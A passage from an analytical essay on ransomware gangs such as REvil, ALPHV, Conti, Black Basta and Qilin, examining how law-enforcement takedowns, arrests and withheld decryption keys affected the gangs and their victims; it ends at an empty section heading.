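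REvil realised that somebody else had its keys. The gang searched its servers, found nothing, and kept sending decryption keys to victims who had paid. A day later it searched again and found traces of the older break-in. On 17 October 0_neday wrote on the XSS forum that the server was compromised and that "they are looking for me". He wished everyone luck and left. Slashdot's *A US/Foreign Government Operation Hijacked the Servers of a Major Ransomware Gang* quotes a Washington Post report that recruitment, negotiations and the distribution of malware stopped soon afterwards. *U.S. Military Has Acted Against Ransomware Groups, General Acknowledges* (Dissent, 2021) records that officials who briefed The New York Times placed the Cyber Command operation in September. The forum messages, however, make October more likely.

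Governments clearly caused this shutdown, though perhaps not in the way they had planned. Alperovitch and Ward point out that losing the website wasn't enough to make the gang quit, since it kept working for a day afterwards. The gang took fright when it found the ally's break-in, which might have exposed its members' names. The ally had tried to keep that break-in hidden. Uren (2021) reads the episode the same way in *Srsly Risky Biz*, where the headline was that Cyber Command had "tripped and spooked" REvil. "Tripped" may be a little unfair, because copying a site with stolen keys was bound to reveal the theft, and Cyber Command presumably accepted that risk.

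The government's response to the Colonial attack had made an operation like this easier to arrange. Tom Kellermann, who advised the Secret Service on cybercrime, told Reuters that the Justice Department's decision to treat ransomware as a national security matter gave the department a legal basis to seek help from the military and intelligence agencies.

Even so, the agencies were not especially quick. They handed over the universal key after 19 days, which left Kaseya victims who hadn't paid with little reason to do so, but the first government action known to have damaged REvil's own operations came about 15 weeks after the attack. By then the gang had been running for two and a half years, nearly twice the average lifespan in the Australian study. If there was a cap on its growth, it took effect only after REvil had become one of the largest ransomware gangs in the world.

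Dmitry Smilyanets of Recorded Future predicted in November that REvil was finished as a brand, and he seems to have been right. Krebs on Security wrote in 2026 that REvil never recovered, though it is less clear what happened to the people behind it.

### Biden, Putin and the fourteen arrests

Biden had first raised ransomware with Putin in person in June 2021, according to The Hill's *US, allied nations force REvil ransomware group offline*, but his warning didn't prevent the Kaseya attack the following month. In October the White House held a meeting on ransomware with more than 30 countries and didn't invite Russia.

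In January 2022, Russian authorities used information from the United States to raid addresses across Russia and detain 14 suspected REvil members. Greig reported in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* that they seized more than 426 million roubles, $600,000 and €500,000 in cash, along with cryptocurrency wallets and nearly two dozen expensive cars. Observers saw the raids as a rare example of the two countries cooperating against hackers.

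Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation stalled. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that the charges over attacks on foreign companies then went no further in Russian courts. Prosecutors focused instead on the illegal use of bank card data, and only eight of the 14 suspects came to trial.

In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the eight. Artem Zayets received four and a half years, Alexey Malozemov five, Ruslan Khansvyarov five and a half, and Daniil Puzyrevsky, described in the case as the leader, six. In June 2025 a court sentenced the other four, Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev, to five years each and released them the same day, counting the time they had already spent in detention. The court also confiscated cars and cash. The Record's *Russia releases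 REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that the case had nothing to do with REvil's ransomware attacks.

These men lost more than three years of their lives, a heavier penalty than most ransomware criminals in Russia face. Biden's pressure seems to deserve credit for the arrests, since the tips came from Washington and Russia seldom prosecutes its own hackers. But the arrests came three months after REvil had closed, so they can't explain why it did. Russia also punished no one in these trials for the Kaseya or JBS attacks. It suspended its safe haven for a few weeks while it had a diplomatic reason to, and once that reason had gone, the defendants faced an ordinary fraud case.

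### The affiliates and the leaders

American prosecutors got further with Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian who had left the region. Vasinskyi, who used the name Rabotnik, was the affiliate they accused of attacking Kaseya. A grand jury indicted him in August 2021, Polish authorities detained him on 8 October, and Poland later extradited him to Texas. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts. In May 2024 a federal court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. (Sodinokibi is another name for REvil's ransomware.) He had taken part in more than 2,500 attacks that demanded a total of over $700 million, though victims paid only some of that.

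The Justice Department announced the charges against Vasinskyi and Yevgeniy Polyanin, a 28-year-old Russian, on 8 November 2021. It accused Polyanin of attacks that included a wave against businesses and government bodies in Texas in August 2019, and seized $6.1 million that it traced to his ransoms. The same day, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about REvil's leaders. In 2023 the Justice Department obtained final forfeiture of the seized money and of 39.9 bitcoin from a related case. Polyanin was still at large when CyberScoop wrote about the Russian releases in June 2025.

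No government publicly identified Unknown until 2026, when Germany's federal criminal police named him as Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old from Krasnodar in southern Russia. They also named Anatoly Kravchuk, 43, as the developer of REvil's software. EU Most Wanted's *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (2026), a notice of 30 March, accuses Shchukin and his accomplices of attacking hundreds of companies. It estimates that GandCrab and REvil took several hundred million euros worldwide, far below the $2 billion often attributed to GandCrab alone.

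In February 2023, American prosecutors asked a court for cryptocurrency accounts that included a wallet tied to Shchukin, which held about $317,000. A speaker at a German hacker conference called him REvil's leader the same year. Krebs on Security also matched the police photographs to pictures from a 2023 birthday party in Krasnodar. If the German police have the right man, Unknown didn't die in July 2021, despite what his colleagues thought, and he was free in Russia two years later. Neither Shchukin nor Kravchuk was among the eight men Russia put on trial.

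Kravchuk may not have left cybercrime. VULONE, a security company, believes he is Quake3, a long-serving moderator on two of the largest Russian-language crime forums, including XSS, where 0_neday posted his farewell. Quake3 was still moderating in January 2024, well after REvil's collapse, and left XSS in 2025 during a dispute that followed the arrest of the forum's alleged administrator. VULONE has only moderate confidence in the match, and the German police haven't endorsed it (Antipov, 2026, *Модератор XSS или создатель вымогателя REvil*).

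On 28 June 2026, Armenia detained a Russian tourist named Aleksandr Ermakov at the request of the United States, which wanted a man of that name over REvil attacks. His lawyers say the Americans are after a different Aleksandr Ermakov, who has a different patronymic and is reportedly already serving a sentence in Russia (SC Media, *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity*, 2026).

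REvil's people therefore fared very differently depending on where they were. The affiliate who attacked Kaseya went to an American prison because police could arrest him in Poland, while the men who Germany says ran the gang and wrote its software are still wanted. The October operation closed REvil because its members feared being identified, but Shchukin has so far lost little from being identified except some cryptocurrency and the freedom to travel.

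### What the pursuit cost the victims

Secret access to a gang's servers becomes much less useful once the gang suspects it exists, and using that access to help victims can make the gang suspicious. An agency focused on destroying the gang therefore has a reason to withhold help from victims. In the Kaseya case, this choice hurt small businesses that couldn't know it was being made.

Joshua Justice owned JustTech, one of the managed service providers that used Kaseya. Without the key, his teams worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month to restore JustTech's systems and those of its clients. He told the Post that clients had cried as they asked him whether their businesses would continue, and that one wondered whether to retire and let his employees go. Analysts estimated that releasing the key early could have saved victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars in recovery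 costs.

Figures from Germany show why a delay of weeks matters even to a victim who never pays a ransom. German police attribute 130 attacks to Shchukin and Kravchuk. Victims paid a total of €1.9 million in 25 of them, but the overall damage exceeded €35.4 million. Most of the harm came from disruption and the cost of recovery, and a working key reduces both if it arrives early enough.

Erich Kron of KnowBe4, a security training company, said that withholding the key hadn't been a fair trade (Gately, 2021, *FBI Withholding Kaseya Ransomware Decryption Key Had 'No Bearing' on REvil*). On 29 September, the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to the FBI's director to ask for the legal and policy reasons for withholding it. They pointed out that the hackers had disappeared before the FBI could carry out its plan.

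When they wrote that letter, the delay seemed to have achieved nothing. Three weeks later REvil was gone, partly because the governments still had access to its servers. That supports the FBI's decision to wait only if releasing the key earlier would have ended that access, and the evidence for that is weak. When the universal key got out, REvil blamed its own coder, and it apparently missed the Post's September story about the FBI being inside its servers. A quiet release through Kaseya in the first week might have worked just as well. But the FBI couldn't have known in July how REvil would react, and a key released within days of the attack might have made the gang more suspicious than one that appeared after it first shut down.

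The official assessment of the harm is harder to defend as a reason for waiting. When officials found that the attack had done less damage than expected, they became more willing to let the victims wait but no less interested in REvil. By that stage they were pursuing the gang more for its notoriety than for the damage it had done that weekend. The benefits went to companies that REvil might have attacked later, and nobody can count those. The harm that waiting did to Kaseya's customers should be easier to measure, but even Kaseya's spokeswoman wasn't sure how many of the 54 direct victims used the key, and she said that many had restored their systems from backups.

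## The Change Healthcare attack of 2024 and the end of ALPHV

In December 2023 the FBI, with help from police in seven other countries, seized the websites of ALPHV, a gang that many of DarkSide's people had joined. Nine weeks later an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles bills and payments for much of American medicine. The gang collected about $22 million, kept the affiliate's share and closed. The government's strongest response had come after the Colonial and Kaseya attacks, but this time the worst attack came after the response, so the crackdown may have helped to cause it.

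### Old members, new software

The FBI's *BlackCat/ALPHV Ransomware Indicators of Compromise*, a notice to companies dated 19 April 2022, linked many of the developers and money launderers of ALPHV, also called BlackCat, to two older gangs, DarkSide and BlackMatter. This is the best evidence that ALPHV grew out of them.

Accounts differ on how close the connection was. The HIPAA Journal's *Blackcat Affiliate Behind Change Healthcare Ransomware Claims Group Stole $22 Million Ransom* treats ALPHV as BlackMatter under a new name. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a gang that recruited from several older ones, including REvil. The FBI's wording fits either account because it concerns individuals. The software was new, however. ALPHV's developers wrote it in Rust, a programming language that, according to the FBI, no ransomware group had used successfully before.

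These criminals did much better under their third name, ALPHV, than under the first two, which they stopped using in 2021. The FBI counted at least 60 compromised organisations by March 2022 and more than 1,000 by September 2023, over half of them in the United States, according to CISA (2023). Victims paid ALPHV hundreds of millions of dollars, which made it the second most prolific ransomware service in the world, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*. DarkSide's victims had paid about $90 million.

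### An informant among the affiliates

The FBI got into ALPHV partly through one of its regular informants, who answered the gang's advertisement for affiliates on a public forum. The agent Tijerino (2023) described the operation to a federal magistrate in Florida in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. A gang member asked questions to test the informant's hacking skills and, satisfied with the answers, sent a login for the affiliates' control panel. Agents then obtained a warrant and explored the panel themselves.

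The FBI also collected the private keys to 946 of the gang's Tor sites. Most of the sites were presumably chat pages, because each victim received a separate address. Tijerino wrote only that investigators had "gained visibility" into the gang's network. The informant's affiliate login would hardly expose that many keys, so the FBI probably had deeper access. According to NetSec.news, agents watched the gang for months and took decryption keys during that time.

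In the Kaseya case the FBI had held back a key while it planned a takedown, but this time it helped victims before it announced anything. It had offered a decryption tool to more than 400 victims by 11 December and more than 500 by the announcement on 19 December, and dozens had used it by then. The Justice Department estimated that the tool had spared them about $68 million in ransom demands, and by 2026 it had raised the figure to $99 million. The gang lost less than that, because victims usually bargain a demand down and many never pay.

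The operation counts as a concentrated response. The FBI's Miami office led it, with help from the Secret Service, Europol and police in Germany, Denmark, Australia, Britain, Spain, Switzerland and Austria. But the Justice Department announced no arrests.

No single attack seems to have triggered the operation. Earlier in 2023 ALPHV had crippled the biggest hotel in Las Vegas, according to The Record's *Europol, DOJ, NCA deny involvement in recent AlphV/BlackCat ‘shutdown’*. But the FBI had been warning companies about the gang for 20 months, and the Justice Department described the harm as the sum of more than 1,000 attacks. This suggests that a gang can draw a concentrated response through its size alone, but that this takes a long time, since ALPHV had been running for about two years.

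### Open season on hospitals

ALPHV's leak site went down for about five days in early December, which the gang blamed on faulty equipment. On 19 December an FBI seizure notice replaced the site, but the gang took it back the same day.

ALPHV could take back its seized site because both it and the FBI held the site's private key, according to Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Action Against ALPHV/BlackCat Ransomware*, and Tor sends visitors to whichever copy went up most recently. ALPHV's leaders carried on even after learning from a published court document that the FBI had been inside their network, whereas REvil's leader had fled in 2021 after discovering a similar break-in.

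ALPHV announced on its recovered site that it was dropping every rule except the ban on attacking Russia and its neighbours. "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere," the group wrote. It blamed the FBI for the change and claimed that more than 3,000 victims, about three times the FBI's total count, would now never get their decryption keys.

The same message raised affiliates' commission to 90% and promised to manage their accounts from separate data centres. Krebs on Security took the higher commission as an attempt to attract affiliates whom the infiltration might have scared off. Affiliates had generally been getting 60 to 80% of a ransom, so the operators were giving up at least half of their own cut. The threat to hospitals may also have been partly meant to attract affiliates, since it gave them more victims to attack.

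The gang then named nearly 70 more victims between mid-December and late February, and health care was the sector it hit most often. In an update to the FBI, CISA and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory on ALPHV, the agencies judged that this was "likely in response" to the administrator's post. (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.)

That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. The agencies didn't publish the number of health care victims or their share of all victims before December. ALPHV's affiliates had also been attacking medical organisations before the gang lifted its ban, which it hadn't enforced very well. The FBI's December affidavit already listed medical facilities among the victims. Two American affiliates who worked with ALPHV between April and December 2023 harmed firms providing medical services and caused patient data from a doctor's office to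 be leaked, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare handles many of the insurance claims and payments that pass between doctors, pharmacists, insurers and governments when Americans see a doctor or fill a prescription. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns one of the country's biggest health insurers.

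In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told a House subcommittee how the attackers got in. On 12 February 2024 they used stolen login details to enter a portal that let staff reach their desktops remotely. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, a common safeguard that requires a code or device as well as a password. The attackers moved through the company's systems and copied data for nine days. They encrypted Change's systems on the morning of 21 February, a day after police in several countries seized the site of ALPHV's rival LockBit.

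UnitedHealth didn't know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres from everything else. Colonial had shut its pipeline for a similar reason. The disconnection seems to have kept the ransomware from spreading, but it also stopped services across the country. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and patients had trouble getting prescriptions for nearly two weeks. Doctors and hospitals kept treating people but couldn't get paid, and Witty mentioned a rural family practice that struggled to make its payroll.

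By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that used Change could process claims again, but payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level on 1 May, ten weeks after the attack. Change handled about 6% of all US health care payments, so even a partial outage left many practices short of cash. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers in early payments and interest-free loans. The hospitals' trade association, the AHA (2024), called the incident the most consequential cyberattack on US health care in history.

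The reported number of people whose data the attackers took kept rising. In July 2024 Change gave the government a placeholder figure of 500, the minimum for a public listing. Later estimates were about 100 million and then 190 million (Lagasse, *190 million people affected by Change Healthcare cyberattack*). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*, the final total was about 192.7 million, more than half the population of the United States. The company told Lagasse's publication that it wasn't aware of anyone misusing the data.

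UnitedHealth reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. That figure leaves out what doctors, hospitals and pharmacies lost, and lawsuits could still add to it.

### The ransom and the fake seizure

Witty told Congress that the decision to pay a ransom was his, and that he made it to protect patients' information. On 1 March an address that researchers had already tied to ALPHV received about 350 bitcoin, worth roughly $22 million. The money then moved in equal parts to seven other accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Ransomware group behind Change Healthcare attack goes dark*. ALPHV took its leak site offline the same day.

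Two days later, somebody calling himself Notchy complained on Ramp, a Russian-language crime forum. He said that he had carried out the attack, that ALPHV had suspended his account and kept the whole ransom, and that he still had Change's data. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that he had four terabytes, while The HIPAA Journal reported six.

ALPHV's website soon displayed a new notice saying the FBI had seized it. Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft, the company that had secretly unlocked files for BlackMatter's victims, found from the page's code that somebody had copied it from the December notice. The Justice Department, Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency all denied involvement. On 5 March the gang wrote on Ramp that it was closing because "the feds" had ruined it, and offered its source code for $5 million. The forum administrator handling Notchy's complaint ruled the closure an exit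 scam.

The evidence for an exit scam is much better here than it was for DarkSide in 2021. The agencies named on the notice denied involvement on the record, the page was a copy, and a former ALPHV administrator confirmed the theft to DataBreaches.net. The similarity also makes the DarkSide case a little clearer, because some of the same people had twice closed a gang just after a notorious attack, and both times they blamed the police while their affiliates went unpaid.

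The 90% commission may have made the theft more tempting. If Notchy was on that rate, he was owed about $20 million and the operators only about $2.2 million, so they got ten times as much by cheating him. A gang normally doesn't cheat its affiliates because it needs them for future attacks, but ALPHV was already having trouble keeping them.

The ransom got UnitedHealth a working decryption tool, according to the former administrator, but the company rebuilt much of Change's technology from scratch anyway. The payment was also supposed to keep the stolen data private, but it didn't. In April 2024 a new gang called RansomHub said it had the data, demanded a second payment and published screenshots of some files. Notchy had probably taken the data to RansomHub. ALPHV couldn't have kept its promise, because the affiliate had his own copy.

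### Where the government's effort went

Washington reacted strongly to the attack, but very little of the reaction reached the people who had carried it out.

On 27 February the FBI, CISA and HHS updated their advisory with new technical details and the warning about hospitals, which might have helped other companies defend themselves. The State Department was already offering up to $10 million for information about the gang, a reward the government had advertised with the December operation. No agency has claimed to have damaged ALPHV between the attack on 21 February and the closure on 5 March, and the agencies' denials about the seizure notice suggest that none had.

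The government put much more effort into keeping healthcare providers solvent. On 5 March HHS announced steps to speed up payments to them, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, eventually advanced more than $3 billion. Like the fuel waivers after the Colonial attack, these measures reduced the harm from the attack but did not hurt the gang.

The rest of the pressure fell on UnitedHealth. The HHS civil rights office, which enforces medical privacy law, opened investigations into Change and its parent because of the attack's "unprecedented impact on patient care and privacy", according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. Committees in both houses of Congress questioned Witty on 1 May, and one member told him, "In this case, you failed" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Nebraska's attorney general sued over the breach,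 and a court has let the case go ahead, The HIPAA Journal reported. Two groups of shareholders also sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had ignored security lapses that led to the attack, according to *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026).

Some of this was reasonable, since the missing safeguard was basic, UnitedHealth could have afforded it, and regulators can reach a company in Minnesota far more easily than a hacker in Russia. Pressure on victims might also make the next attack harder, but it doesn't limit the growth of a gang that has already been paid.

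As of early December 2026, US prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone over the Change attack, and no agency seems to have announced recovering any of the 350 bitcoin. After the Colonial attack, the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid within a month.

Prosecutors have convicted three ALPHV affiliates, but for attacks in 2023, before the one on Change Healthcare. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, both American cybersecurity professionals, each received four years in prison in April 2026. They had worked with a third man, Angelo Martino, and paid ALPHV 20% of a $1.2 million ransom. Martino was a ransom negotiator. While working for five victims, he secretly sold the gang information about how much the victims' insurance would cover, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. Investigators seized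 $10 million of his assets. He received 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

All three lived in the United States. Goldberg fled abroad, and the FBI followed him through ten countries. As with REvil, the people who went to prison were those law enforcement could reach.

### Did the crackdown provoke the attack?

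If the December operation caused the Change attack, it cost victims far more than it saved them. It saved them $99 million at most, and the attack cost UnitedHealth alone about 30 times that. The argument that the operation provoked the attack is that the gang said it was lifting its rules because of the FBI, the agencies believed that affiliates had responded, and nine weeks later an affiliate attacked a company central to the American health care system.

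But Notchy would probably have attacked Change anyway. He described himself as a long-time affiliate, so the 90% offer hadn't recruited him, although it might have persuaded him to stay. He had access to a rich company through a weakly protected portal. The old ban also might not have covered Change, since it is a payments company and doesn't treat patients. DarkSide's rules similarly hadn't covered pipelines.

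Even so, the crackdown could have made a small difference. Notchy had nine days inside the network to find out what Change did. A nervous operator that still checked its affiliates' targets could have told him to stop before he encrypted anything, but after December ALPHV had publicly given up any reason to do that. Even if it had stopped him, Notchy could have taken his access to another gang. The FBI's operation probably made an attack of this kind somewhat more likely, but there isn't enough evidence for a stronger claim.

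### Did it break the gang?

ALPHV closed 11 weeks after the FBI's announcement. The Record said it had "limped along" until then while trying to win back affiliates. Will Thomas, a cybercrime researcher, told CyberScoop that affiliates had probably lost millions of dollars to the FBI's decryption tool, and that he wasn't surprised the gang had shut down. The higher commission also suggests that ALPHV was struggling, since it would have had little need to halve its own income if it were doing well.

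On the other hand, ALPHV closed right after collecting one of its biggest ransoms. Perhaps the $22 million was enough for its operators to retire on. Or they may have expected a much harder pursuit after the Change attack and quit before it began, as DarkSide's operators probably did after Colonial. In that case, the first crackdown mattered less to their decision than the prospect of a second.

A rough calculation supports the view that the December operation did real damage. Suppose victims had paid ALPHV $200 million over its first two years, which is about the least that "hundreds of millions" could mean. At a 20% cut, the operators would have earned around $20 million a year. Stealing Notchy's share would then have been worth about one year's income, a poor reason to abandon a profitable business. After December the operators were taking only 10%, from affiliates who had good reason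 to leave, so the same theft might have been worth several years' income. This is only a guess at the gang's finances, but it explains why ALPHV would cheat an affiliate over this ransom after apparently paying out on many earlier ones.

The crackdown could therefore have both weakened ALPHV and made it more dangerous. A gang that expects to be in business next year has reasons to pay its affiliates and to avoid targets that would enrage a government. The FBI weakened both reasons by greatly reducing the time ALPHV could expect to stay in business, but it did not arrest the gang's leaders. DarkSide and REvil had responded to pressure in 2021 by promising more caution. ALPHV had already lost its secrecy and much of its affiliates' trust, so it had less to gain from being careful.

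The ALPHV brand never recovered. It had lasted about 28 months, well above the 16-month average in the Australian study, and had grown larger than DarkSide or BlackMatter. Brett Callow of Emsisoft told The Record that its operators would almost certainly return under a new name unless $22 million was enough for them, and the former administrator said that a rebrand was pending. Nobody seems to have linked the operators to a later gang as firmly as the FBI linked ALPHV to DarkSide. They may have retired, or they may have hidden the connection better this time. In April 2026 the US government was still offering a reward for information about them.

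## Hospital attacks after which the gang carried on

Even the notoriety that comes from attacking hospitals is not enough on its own to ruin a ransomware gang. Between 2021 and 2024, Conti disrupted care across Ireland, Black Basta did so at a large American hospital chain, and Qilin did so in much of London. Conti kept growing for most of a year after its attack, Black Basta lasted about eight more months, and Qilin has since become the most active gang in the world.

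### Ireland's health service and Conti

Conti's ransomware began encrypting the systems of Ireland's public health service, the HSE, early on 14 May 2021, a week after the attack on Colonial Pipeline and a day after DarkSide said it was closing. According to a review by the consultancy PwC for the HSE, the hackers had been inside the network for eight weeks, since an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. The HSE switched off its whole network to stop the ransomware from spreading, but by then the hackers had encrypted about 80% of its systems. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals around the country cancelled appointments and scans. The HSE didn't finish decrypting its servers until 21 September.

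Conti reportedly demanded about $20 million, and the Irish government said it would not pay. On 20 May the gang gave the HSE the decryption key for free, while still threatening to sell or publish patients' data. Crime forums had just begun banning ransomware advertisements, so Conti may have been frightened. But the key was worth little to the gang once the government had publicly refused to pay, and the gang still had the stolen data to bargain with.

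The key helped the HSE much more. PwC thought recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without it. Even so, the attack had cost the HSE more than €80 million by late 2022, and the HSE estimated that it would need about €657 million over seven years to fix the weaknesses PwC had found.

The Irish state put most of its effort into getting hospitals working again. In early September, about 16 weeks after the attack, Irish police seized several web domains that the hackers had used. The response to REvil had taken a similar time, 15 weeks, but Conti, unlike REvil, didn't close. When Conti handed over the key, the FBI had counted more than 400 organisations that the gang had attacked worldwide, including at least 16 American healthcare and emergency networks. By January 2022 the FBI's count had passed 1,000, and it estimated that victims had paid more than $150 million. Chainalysis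 ranked Conti as the highest-earning gang of 2021.

Conti's trouble began with the war in Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded, the gang declared its full support for the Russian government. Two days later a Ukrainian with access to its systems leaked about 60,000 of its internal chat messages, and more leaks followed. Researchers who followed the gang also reported that victims largely stopped paying, because they feared that paying a gang allied with Moscow would break sanctions.

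Conti still crippled much of Costa Rica's government that April, and the country's president declared a national emergency in May. The United States offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. Conti was already winding down and soon abandoned its name. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that many of Conti's members moved to other gangs, including Black Basta and Royal.

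Notoriety helped to end Conti, but mainly because of the gang's politics. Conti had already survived its attack on Ireland's health service, the HSE, and grown a great deal afterwards. The United States and Britain didn't sanction people they linked to Conti until February 2023, 21 months after the HSE attack and several months after the gang had disbanded.

### Ascension and Black Basta

Ascension runs about 140 hospitals in the United States. On 8 May 2024 it noticed unusual activity on its network, which it later traced to an employee who had downloaded a malicious file by mistake. Staff lost access to electronic patient records, some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere, and nurses had to order tests and medicines on paper. Ascension restored its records system by 14 June, more than five weeks later. It notified about 5.6 million people that the hackers might have taken their data. It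 also reported a net loss of $1.1 billion for the financial year, which it blamed partly on the attack.

Two days after the attack on Ascension, the FBI, CISA and HHS published an advisory about Black Basta. They counted more than 500 organisations that its affiliates had attacked since April 2022. The advisory gave defenders technical details, much as February's advisory on ALPHV had. Later that month, police in Europe and North America seized servers from several networks that delivered malware for ransomware gangs, but they must have started planning that operation well before the attack. No government announced a takedown of Black Basta's own sites.

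The gang had expected much worse consequences. In February 2025 somebody published about 200,000 of its internal messages, covering the year from September 2023. In the days after the Ascension attack, members wrote that the FBI and CISA would have to get involved, and they worried about what would happen if a patient died. They discussed giving Ascension the key for free and demanding money only for the stolen data, as Conti had tried in Ireland. The leader also had a developer working on new ransomware so the group could return under another name.

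These messages are better evidence of fear than any of the public statements gangs made after Colonial, because the members were writing to each other and had no audience to impress. They show that the members believed in something like a visibility threshold and thought they had just crossed it. Yet they went on breaking into companies, while looking for an easy way to make the attack seem less cruel and preparing a rebrand.

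In June 2024, about six weeks after the Ascension attack, Armenian authorities detained Black Basta's leader at the request of the United States, but they released him within days. German and Ukrainian police have since named him as Oleg Nefedov, a Russian. In the leaked chats he claimed that he had called on high-ranking officials to get him home, though this may be only a boast. American investigators had been interested in him since his time in Conti, so Ascension probably wasn't the reason for the arrest. But if Armenia had held him, it would look as if Washington had ruined the gang within six weeks of a hospital attack, and the case would seem to strongly support the idea of a threshold.

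Black Basta named its last victims in January 2025. The person who leaked its chats claimed to be punishing it for attacking Russian banks. By then its members were quarrelling and some had left. German police later counted about 700 victims. If the American and German figures are comparable, perhaps 200 of them were attacked after the May 2024 advisory.

The members took their methods with them. Black Basta often flooded an employee's inbox with junk mail and then called, posing as the company's IT help desk, to offer a fix. Security researchers soon saw the same trick in attacks they linked to another gang, Cactus.

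### Synnovis and Qilin

Qilin attacked Synnovis on 3 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Ascension attack. Synnovis, a partnership between the diagnostics company Synlab and two NHS hospital trusts, tests blood and other samples for London hospitals. Hospitals cancelled operations, diverted ambulances and appealed nationally for blood donors, according to TechRadar's *Russia-linked Qilin group says it was responsible for London hospitals cyberattack*. Qilin demanded $50 million.

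The attack delayed more than 1,000 cancer treatments, postponed more than 1,000 operations and cancelled 2,000 outpatient appointments, according to an Independent report quoted in Dissent's (2025) *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*. Synnovis also had to throw away 20,000 blood samples from 13,500 patients because it couldn't test them in time. Hackread's *Qilin Ransomware Attack on NHS Causes Patient Death in London* reports nearly 600 patient safety incidents, two of them severe.

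In June 2025 the trust that runs King's College Hospital said its review had found that the attack had led to a long wait for a blood test result, and that this wait had contributed to one patient's death. The review did not call the delay the only cause. The evidence is firmer than in most ransomware cases because doctors who had the patient's records made the connection.

Synnovis and the NHS trusts decided together not to pay. Qilin then published about 400 gigabytes of data. Computer Weekly reported that Synnovis was still notifying NHS organisations almost 18 months after the attack.

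Qilin carried on after an attack in a capital city that involved a death, a shortage of blood and a $50 million demand, which should have been serious enough to trigger government escalation. Greig writes that Qilin faced more scrutiny from law enforcement in 2024 but quickly returned with attacks on the government of Palau and a large American newspaper chain. In January 2026 the FBI seized the Ramp forum, where Qilin's administrator had advertised for affiliates, but many other gangs used it too.

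The first arrest of a suspected leading member came from the investigation of a much smaller crime. In September 2024 Qilin attacked a logistics company in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and demanded $165,000, about one three-hundredth of what it had demanded from Synnovis. State police infiltrated the gang and watched it for months, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Festnahme im Ausland*. They also got into the computer of a suspected developer nicknamed "snake", a Russian whom Japanese police later arrested while he was on holiday in Osaka. The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026) dates the arrest to 26 May 2026, almost two years after the attack on Synnovis.

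*Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (Cluley, 2026) reports that German detectives are investigating whether the suspect was involved in the Synnovis attack, and that British police are considering whether their own inquiry could lead to a charge of unlawful killing. Such a charge would be hard to prove. In 2020 a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take a seriously ill woman 30 kilometres further, and she died. German prosecutors considered a homicide case but dropped it because they couldn't show that the delay had killed her.

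The arrest of Qilin's developer had no obvious effect on the number of attacks, although the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia called it the biggest blow German investigators had struck against cybercrime. The gang was credited with 127 attacks in July 2026, two months after the arrest. In August it claimed an attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, an American law enforcement agency, and allegedly took information about the targets of the agency's investigations. *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (Krebs, 2026) reports that by 11 November Qilin had claimed at least 365 victims in three months, or about 120 a month, which is close to the July figure.

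Qilin has grown over the longer term. ntv's *NRW-Polizei gelingt "historischer Erfolg" gegen Russen-Hacker* (2026) puts the total number of companies it has attacked at almost 4,000. That is an average of about 80 a month over the roughly four years since Qilin started, and its recent rate was one and a half times that. It has also lasted about three times as long as the average gang in the Australian study.

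Qilin's income may help explain why no government has made it a special target. Victims have paid it more than $140 million of the $2.9 billion it demanded. That is an average of roughly $35,000 per company attacked, including those that paid nothing. ALPHV took about a sixth of Qilin's total from Change Healthcare alone. Most of Qilin's victims are too small to make national news, and its few notorious attacks are a tiny part of its business.

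The gang's leaders also seem to be out of reach. The Insider reports that investigators have identified three more, all believed to be in Russia. Krebs used leaked records to trace the administrator to a 36-year-old in St Petersburg who often flies to the Russian resort of Sochi but appears never to have flown abroad. If Krebs has the right man, the method that worked in Osaka won't work on him.

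### Old members of Conti, arrested in Ukraine

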